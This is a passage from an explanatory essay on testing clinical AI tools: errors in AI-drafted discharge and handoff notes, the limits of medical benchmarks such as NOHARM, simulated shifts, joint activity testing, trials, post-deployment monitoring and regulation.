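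But a summary can be approvable and still unsafe. If 92 percent of AI summaries were approvable and 26.2 percent had a harm score of at least 3, then at least 18 percent must have been both. A minor edit might fix a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong dose, but only if the doctor sees it. The London study relied on doctors reading fluent drafts, and the paediatric trial suggests that such readers judge some errors poorly.

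The London study also used stored records rather than live work, and it covered hospital stays with a median length of three days rather than emergency visits. By the time these patients go home, several people have written down what happened. A language model can read all of it, while a tired junior doctor may skim. At an emergency handoff, the doctor may not have written down some of what matters. This difference could explain why AI did well in London and worse in New York, although the London model was also newer.

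*Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* reports a similar result for emergency patients. In the study, 21 emergency physicians compared one-sentence summaries written by AI and by physicians for 99 recorded visits. They rated the AI's summaries higher for accuracy (4.18 versus 3.40 out of 5), completeness and usefulness. The AI drew on notes from many earlier visits, which an emergency doctor rarely has time to read. The reviewers still preferred the physician's summary 38 percent of the time, and found that physicians' summaries showed more feeling for the patient's situation.

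Other hospitals have had less impressive results than London's. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from several departments of a Dutch hospital. Total quality scores were equal, but the AI versions were less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3 percent of the AI versions, compared with 95.5 percent of the physicians' versions.

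In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues tested AI-drafted discharge notes in a simulated record system in Seoul. Six physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases without AI, then edited AI drafts for the same cases after an hour's break. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Independent physicians rated the edited notes slightly higher than those written without AI on every measure, including correctness (4.38 compared with 4.20).

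The unedited drafts scored higher still for correctness, at 4.45, but this is probably too little evidence to conclude that editing made the notes slightly worse. The raters agreed poorly about correctness, and when Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case, the three kinds of note no longer differed clearly on it. The edited notes were rated more useful than the handwritten ones in both analyses.

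One draft included a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This matches the paediatric trial, where clinicians caught most unsupported additions. It also suggests that departments where junior doctors sign most of the discharge papers will miss more of these errors, though one error and six physicians are too few to establish that. For five of the six physicians, the edited note was closer to the AI's draft than to what they had written themselves. A draft largely determines what the final note contains, much as a prediction can influence a nurse's judgement.

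The time savings look modest across a department. The Seoul hospital has about 60,000 emergency visits a year, and emergency physicians discharge roughly 70 percent of those patients, or 115 a day. Saving 35 seconds on each patient would free just over an hour a day, shared among all the doctors. Seeing the same cases twice probably exaggerated the saving. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial in Kyoto with simulated eye patients, found no clear time saving on discharge summaries, and referrals took longer with AI. If doctors used the 35 seconds to check every abbreviation against the chart, the notes they signed would be better, but they would save no time.

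Hospitals are already using AI-drafted discharge summaries for real patients. Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) report high adoption at a Dutch academic hospital in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, began its own pilot, and *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reports senior doctors' concern that clinically relevant information will go missing. High adoption doesn't rule out such omissions, because staff may be happy with a draft whose gaps they haven't noticed.

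The people who receive a note may judge it differently from those who sign it. Hagland (2026), in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, describes nurses reviewing 117 AI summaries for children after surgery. The AI could make surgeons' notes clearer, but the review left questions about accuracy and timeliness. A nurse caring for a child at 6 pm needs to know what has changed since the surgeon's noon note, and even a faithful summary of that note won't include those changes.

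### From "possible sepsis" to the wrong treatment

Language models can also leave out a clinician's uncertainty. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning from clinicians' edits, gives the example of a draft stating that a patient had sepsis when the clinician had recorded treatment for "possible sepsis". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of AI drafts, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. The study covered only passages that clinicians changed, so it doesn't measure how many overconfident sentences they left alone.

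In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a fever, breathlessness and low blood pressure. The doctor suspects sepsis from a chest infection but isn't sure. At 7:40 pm, near the end of her shift, the doctor types, "treated empirically for possible sepsis, ?chest. Clot in lung not excluded, scan if no better by midnight." The AI drafts a handoff note: "The patient had sepsis from a chest infection and received antibiotics and fluids, with improvement in blood pressure."

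She reads the draft and signs it. The antibiotics, fluids and blood pressure are all correct, sepsis was her leading theory, and nothing conflicts with what she remembers. The draft contains no invented treatment for her to catch, and nothing in it shows that a sentence about the clot is missing.

At 9 pm, a ward doctor covering 40 patients copies "sepsis, chest infection" from a woman's handoff note onto his list. He would get full marks on a test that compared his list with the note. At 1 am, a nurse calls him because the woman's blood pressure has dropped and she needs more oxygen. Patients with sepsis often get worse like this, so he orders more fluid and a stronger antibiotic. But she has a large clot in her lung, and the extra fluid puts more strain on her heart. She doesn't get a blood thinner until a senior doctor questions the diagnosis at eight the next morning.

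If the ward doctor had read the emergency doctor's own words, he would have known that the woman was supposed to have a scan if she was no better at midnight. Her fall in blood pressure, which seemed to confirm sepsis, would then have been a reason to doubt it.

Other software may read the note as well. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examines how language models respond to notes to which an earlier model has added padding or extra diagnoses. If the woman's hospital used a diagnostic model overnight, the model would start from "sepsis" just as the ward doctor did, and its agreement with him would look like a second opinion even though both had relied on the same note.

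A short phone call at 7:40 could have prevented all of this. Under I-PASS, the ward doctor would have repeated the plan back, "So it's sepsis from her chest, she's on antibiotics, and there's nothing outstanding?" The emergency doctor would then have told him about the scan. A tidy written note makes that call seem unnecessary, so a hospital that introduces AI drafts has a good reason to insist on it. The half-minute that the draft saves could cover part of the time the call takes.

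## Tests that come closer to working conditions

Comparing each AI handoff note with the chart might reveal that the note left out a warning about a clot. But it wouldn't show how the doctor who receives the note treats the patient at 1 am, because that also depends on what else he knows and how many other patients he has. Researchers disagree about how much of this a better benchmark could capture.

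### Can a benchmark measure safety?

Zhang and colleagues wrote in an early version of their position paper that benchmarks often reveal very little about whether a system is ready for use. In the final version, for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, they wrote that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" readiness. The later claim is easier to defend, since a test can be informative without settling whether a system is ready.

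Others want to repair benchmarks. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that researchers can and should check whether a benchmark measures the clinical task it is supposed to represent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) audited 56 medical benchmarks and found that they were badly disconnected from clinical practice, risked including questions from the models' training data, and neglected how models handle uncertainty. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a shift towards more demanding tests, in which a model has to use tools, hold a conversation or work through a whole clinical process.

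*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* estimates how much such improvements could achieve, using data from a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). In that study, members of the public used language models to help identify a medical condition. The models alone were right 95 percent of the time when given a complete description written by doctors, 83 percent with descriptions in patients' own words, and 64 percent in back-and-forth conversations. People using the models were right 34 percent of the time, no better than people without them.

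A benchmark built from real conversations would therefore have closed about half of the gap, but its score would still have been nearly twice the real result. The rest of the gap depended on what people did with the answers. These figures come from one study of the public, and clinicians would probably lose less accuracy when using a model because they know which details matter.

NOHARM, a benchmark from December 2025, scores potential harm directly, and both sides of the dispute can cite it. Nigam Shah worked on both NOHARM and the position paper. The benchmark uses 100 questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. For these cases, physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or sending the patient to an emergency department. They judged whether each action was appropriate and how much harm could result from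 wrongly taking or omitting it.

In a version of the study that tested 20 language models and four medical search tools, the worst system made at least one potentially severe error in 24.6 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of severe errors were omissions. A multiple-choice exam would detect few of these, because it lists the right action among the options. Systems that recommended very little tended to be less safe, and a baseline that never recommended treatment or further tests did worse than every language model.

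NOHARM shows that a benchmark can measure something much closer to safety than the share of correct diagnoses. But the team's randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians supports the sceptics, because it found a problem that the benchmark scores couldn't have revealed. Although AI help improved their answers, the physicians often left out valuable recommendations from the AI and scored lower than many of the systems did alone.

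The cases were also mostly low-urgency problems from outpatient clinics, and the raters considered only medical harm to the patient in each case. If a model recommended an unnecessary scan that harmed only the people waiting behind that patient, its safety score would not fall, though a separate score for restraint could.

### What a correlation of 0.6 can predict

Across models, safety scores on NOHARM had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.64 with scores on existing benchmarks of general ability and medical knowledge. A correlation of 1 would mean that a straight line predicted the safety scores perfectly from the benchmark scores, and 0 would mean that a straight line didn't help predict them.

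The benchmark accounts for 37 to 41 percent of the variation in safety scores (the correlation squared). Using it to predict a model's safety score would typically reduce the error by only about 22 percent compared with guessing that every model is average.

A hospital choosing between two models would want to know how often the one with the higher benchmark score is also safer. If both kinds of score follow a bell curve, the probability is:

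½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

With the arcsine in radians, a correlation of 0.62 gives 71 percent, so choosing by benchmark score would mean choosing the less safe model about three times in ten.

The benchmark would do worse if the hospital considered only high-scoring models. If their scores varied a third as much as those of all models, the correlation among them would fall to about 0.25, and the benchmark would pick the safer of two models only 58 percent of the time. Similarly, in another version of the NOHARM study, which covered 28 models, safety correlated with scores on the older benchmarks across the full range of models but not among the best ones.

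With only about 30 models, the correlation is uncertain, and its 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't measure how much harm any model does. If every model made twice as many severe errors, it could stay the same. A poor benchmark score is therefore a decent reason to reject a model, but a small lead among good models isn't much of a reason to choose one. Zhang and colleagues recommend using benchmarks in much the same way.

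### From stored cases to live patients

The other available tests are listed roughly in order of realism. The costs are approximate. Joint activity testing is a method for choosing cases, and researchers can also use it within a simulation.

| Test | What it can reveal | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test on stored cases | Answers that change when data are missing or reworded | Days or weeks of expert time | What staff do |
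| Silent mode | Faults in live data, number of alerts | Months of connecting and checking | What staff do |
| Timed written or recorded cases | Whether advice arrives in time to matter | About an hour per clinician | Teams and other patients |
| Full simulation | How a team reorganises its work | Room, equipment and actors | Rare events, habits formed over months |
| Joint activity testing | Effects of good and bad advice | Many participants | How often bad advice occurs |
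| Small live study | Whether staff use the tool, frequent harm | Weeks of close supervision | Rare harm |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better | Thousands of patients, often years | Versions released later |
| Monitoring after deployment | Decline over time | Permanent staff and data | What would have happened without the tool |

A stress test changes stored cases to see what a model depends on. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) warns that models can answer some benchmark questions about medical images from the text alone, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well they read the images. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends checking the stage of care and the source of each input. For a sepsis model, a team could delete everything that staff recorded after they first suspected an infection, then delay the blood results by an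 hour. This takes far less time than a live study, and a model that fails needs no further testing. A model that passes can run in silent mode, where the team can find out how late blood results actually arrive.

### Two minutes to decide about an injured child

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added time pressure. Thirty-five clinicians from six American health systems decided whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In each of 12 cases, a recorded voice gave the ambulance report and examination findings over about 90 seconds, as a colleague might at the bedside. The clinicians then had 30 more seconds to finish answering.

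In three cases they had no AI. In another three, a display collected the key facts as the voice reported them. In the remaining six, the same display added risk estimates and recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the recommendations as with no AI (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Displaying only the facts had no clear effect.

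Other results make it doubtful that the recommendations caused most of this improvement. For 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to get a recommendation, the clinician finished the case before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians corrected a wrong answer after seeing a recommendation only 16 times. The accuracy of the recommendation also had no detectable effect on whether they decided correctly.

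Even the answers clinicians settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64 percent of the time. Early answers with the facts alone were right 55 percent of the time, although the displays were identical up to that point. Chance or differences between the cases may explain some of the gap. But some clinicians said a recommendation had made them stop and think, so the effect may be real but smaller than the odds ratio suggests.

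The more useful result is probably that about half of the first answers came before the clinicians had heard any examination findings. An AI that waits for complete information may be more accurate, but its advice will often come too late.

### An anaesthesia team with a new display

In *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen teams, each made up of an anaesthetist and a nurse, in a simulated operating theatre in Germany. Each team looked after a manikin during an appendix operation. Two minutes in, the simulated patient began to develop malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to anaesthetic drugs.

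Half of the pairs had a touchscreen prototype called Cassandra. When they entered a suspected diagnosis, it displayed the expected symptoms and six alternative diagnoses. A researcher in the next room updated the display by hand.

Pairs who had Cassandra were no faster at diagnosis, taking an average of 545 seconds compared with 519 for the others. But with seven pairs in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about four minutes faster with Cassandra to five minutes slower, so the study provides almost no evidence about its effect on speed.

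It was much better at showing how the software changed the work. Nurses with Cassandra took a larger part in the diagnosis and rated their workload about 28 percent lower. Every pair with the software ordered a blood gas test, which helps confirm the condition, while many of the other pairs made a diagnosis without one. Pairs with the software also tended to phone a senior doctor later, because they consulted the screen first.

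That last change could be harmless or dangerous. Without the software, the phone call rarely affected the diagnosis, since the anaesthetist had usually made up their mind. But if Cassandra had pointed to the wrong condition, a later call would have delayed the best chance to correct the error. The simulation didn't include a wrong output, so it couldn't test this.

### Testing people with good and bad advice

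Joint activity testing, which the Ohio State researchers used with nurses, is designed to fill that gap. It compares how people perform with and without AI on cases of varying difficulty, including cases where the AI's output is very helpful and cases where it is very misleading.

Silent mode can add an estimate of how often misleading outputs occur. Suppose that nurses working alone miss 50 of 1,000 emergencies, and silent mode shows that 30 of the 1,000 get a falsely reassuring score. Joint testing finds that the tool raises the miss rate from 5 to 40 percent when the score is falsely reassuring and halves it otherwise. The hospital could then expect 12 misses among the 30 patients and about 24 among the other 970, for a total of 36 instead of 50. The tool would reduce misses overall but probably add about ten among patients with a misleading score, so the hospital would know which patients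 to protect.

The method can also test a proposed remedy. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied 259 clinicians making treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions made their decisions worse. When the system withheld those predictions, the clinicians' accuracy partly recovered, to 55 percent, but they missed more patients who needed treatment, possibly because some took the absence of a prediction as reassurance. A developer who scored only the displayed predictions would have seen the system's accuracy rise without detecting the missed patients.

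### A simulated shift for a sepsis tool

Most of the problems described in earlier sections could appear in one simulated shift. In the following design, a team of one doctor and one nurse looks after six patients, played by a mix of actors and manikins, for just under two hours. Half of the teams have a sepsis tool, and the other half see the same patients without it. Both groups also get phone calls, questions from relatives and an ECG to check.

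| Minute | Event | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A correct alert for a confused woman with pneumonia appears while the doctor is ordering a child's medication | Time until someone examines her, and any error in the child's order |
| 45 | A false alert appears for a man whose recent seizure raised his pulse and lactate | Time spent on him, and any unnecessary antibiotics |
| 65 | The tool gives a risk of 3 percent to a man with an infected gallbladder, who is grey and drowsy | Whether anyone acts on how he looks |
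| 85 | A child with asthma, whom the tool isn't assessing, starts to tire | Time until someone notices |
| 105 | A second doctor takes over after a five-minute handoff | Which risks and unfinished tests they can describe |

The man with the infected gallbladder takes a beta blocker, which keeps his pulse slow, and steroids, which can hide a fever. These drugs make the tool's error plausible, but an attentive nurse could still see that he is ill. His blood results haven't come back by the handoff. If the first doctor says "low risk" and moves on, the second doctor inherits the tool's mistake without having seen the score.

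The test would mainly compare teams with and without the tool, across all six patients. A hospital might find that the woman with pneumonia gets antibiotics ten minutes sooner but the child waits eight minutes longer. The observers could then replay the video and ask the staff what they had noticed. This would help distinguish a nurse who never saw the 3 percent from one who saw it and was reassured.

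A reliable estimate of the tool's effect would need many teams. Suppose 80 percent of teams without the tool act promptly on the man with the infected gallbladder, but only 50 percent of those with it do. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 39 teams in each group, which would take roughly 150 hours in the simulation room. Most hospitals couldn't do that for every product. Five or six teams would be enough to reveal an alert that nobody notices or a handoff screen that hides pending tests, and the hospital could fix those problems before testing the tool on patients.

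### Small live studies and large trials

The next step is to let staff use the tool on real patients under close supervision. The DECIDE-AI guideline covers how to report such studies, including how staff used the system, how far they followed its advice and what errors occurred, but it doesn't set a standard that a tool has to pass. In the SHAKED pilot, doctors used the system less and less, which tests on stored cases could not have revealed.

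*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies published up to February 2025. Of the 20 with information on real-world evaluation, eight (40 percent) tested a system live or prospectively, seven relied only on past records, and one used simulation. That share may not be typical of emergency AI as a whole, because the review looked for studies of implementation, clinical integration or performance in emergency departments, and its search found only 194 results. The review also found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with fitting the tool into records and workflow, and involving clinicians, than with the algorithm's performance alone.

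Randomised trials of language models are much rarer. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on these models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials. Many of the others probably described early work that wasn't ready for a trial, but 0.4 percent is still very low for a technology that hospitals are already using.

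Trials that measure deaths have to be large. To detect a fall in sepsis mortality from 10 to 9 percent, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 13,500 people with sepsis in each group. The two San Diego departments in the COMPOSER study treated about 230 such patients a month, so they would need nearly ten years to recruit enough. Fifty similar departments could do it in about five months. Randomising whole hospitals would require more patients, but trials seem to take so long partly because hospitals work alone.

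### Monitoring after deployment

A tool that passes a trial can still deteriorate. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds during the study, and none kept its pre-deployment performance. Calibration, or how well estimated risks match actual rates, often worsened before any detectable change in the AUROC, which measures how well a system ranks patients by risk. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would therefore have noticed the deterioration late.

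Changes in the timing and availability of data were more closely associated with the decline than changes in the patients. If a laboratory started sending results 40 minutes later and a model treated missing results as normal, the model's risk estimates would fall even though patients were just as sick. Missing and late data were early signs of trouble in Kopanitsa's study, and a hospital can monitor them without waiting weeks for patients' outcomes.

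Calibration can worsen even when a tool is working, because effective treatment makes correct risk estimates look too high. Kopanitsa didn't use patients' outcomes to measure benefit, so some of the drift could reflect successful treatment. But the drift was also linked to missing and late data, which suggests another cause for at least part of it. To tell these causes apart, a hospital needs a comparison, such as a department that hasn't started using the tool.

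### What regulators require

American and European regulators expect some testing with users, but they don't generally require proof that patients do better. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates many diagnostic and alerting programs as medical devices, though the law exempts some software whose reasoning clinicians can check for themselves. For devices where a mistake in use could cause serious harm, the agency's guidance recommends simulated-use testing with at least 15 people from each group of users. Tests of this size are good at finding common problems but can miss less common ones. A mistake that one nurse in 20 would make has only about a 54 percent chance of occurring in a test with 15 nurses.

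The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, taking into account the setting and the users' training. Manufacturers also have to evaluate clinical evidence and keep collecting data after a product goes on sale. The AI Act will add human oversight duties for high-risk systems, but these don't apply yet. None of these rules specifically requires a test with several patients, interruptions and a handoff.

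### The case against more testing

Patients can die if more testing delays a useful tool. If COMPOSER saved 22 patients in five months, waiting two more years would have led to about 105 more deaths in those two departments. The lower estimate of nine patients in five months would still mean about 43. A hospital group can avoid much of this delay by introducing a tool at one site after another in random order, using the sites that are still waiting as the comparison. If the group could not have installed the tool everywhere at once anyway, the trial makes few patients wait longer.

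AI models also change faster than trials can finish. By the time the Boston results appeared in Science, o1 was 16 months old. This is a serious problem for any trial that evaluates one version of one model. It matters less for findings about when an alert appears, who receives it and what they do next, which can still hold when the model changes. A hospital could repeat the stress tests and silent mode for each new version, and save large trials for testing the alert and the staff's response together. But if a better model makes errors rare, staff may stop looking for them, so some of the tests with people need repeating too.

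Simulations can also mislead by being unrealistic. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from a series of images. One objected, "We don't actually work this way," because in practice they would also consider factors such as smoking, braces and age. The specialists expected to consult AI mainly on difficult cases. Turchi and colleagues suggest that a rapid series of cases may itself encourage over-reliance on AI, so some experiments could exaggerate the problem.

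In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) add that a wrong suggestion in a real clinic might prompt a test that helps the patient. An experiment that only records whether the clinician accepted the suggestion would count this as a failure. They also warn against assuming that results for an AI in one role, such as a second opinion, will hold in another, such as an alert.

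Simulation can also make a tool look better than it is. People who know they are being watched may check more carefully, and a two-hour exercise can't reproduce the effect of closing false alerts for six months. Researchers could measure this bias by running the simulated shift shortly before a small live study of the same tool with the same staff. If nurses examined every flagged patient in the simulation but only half of those flagged in the department, the hospital would know how far to trust its next simulation.
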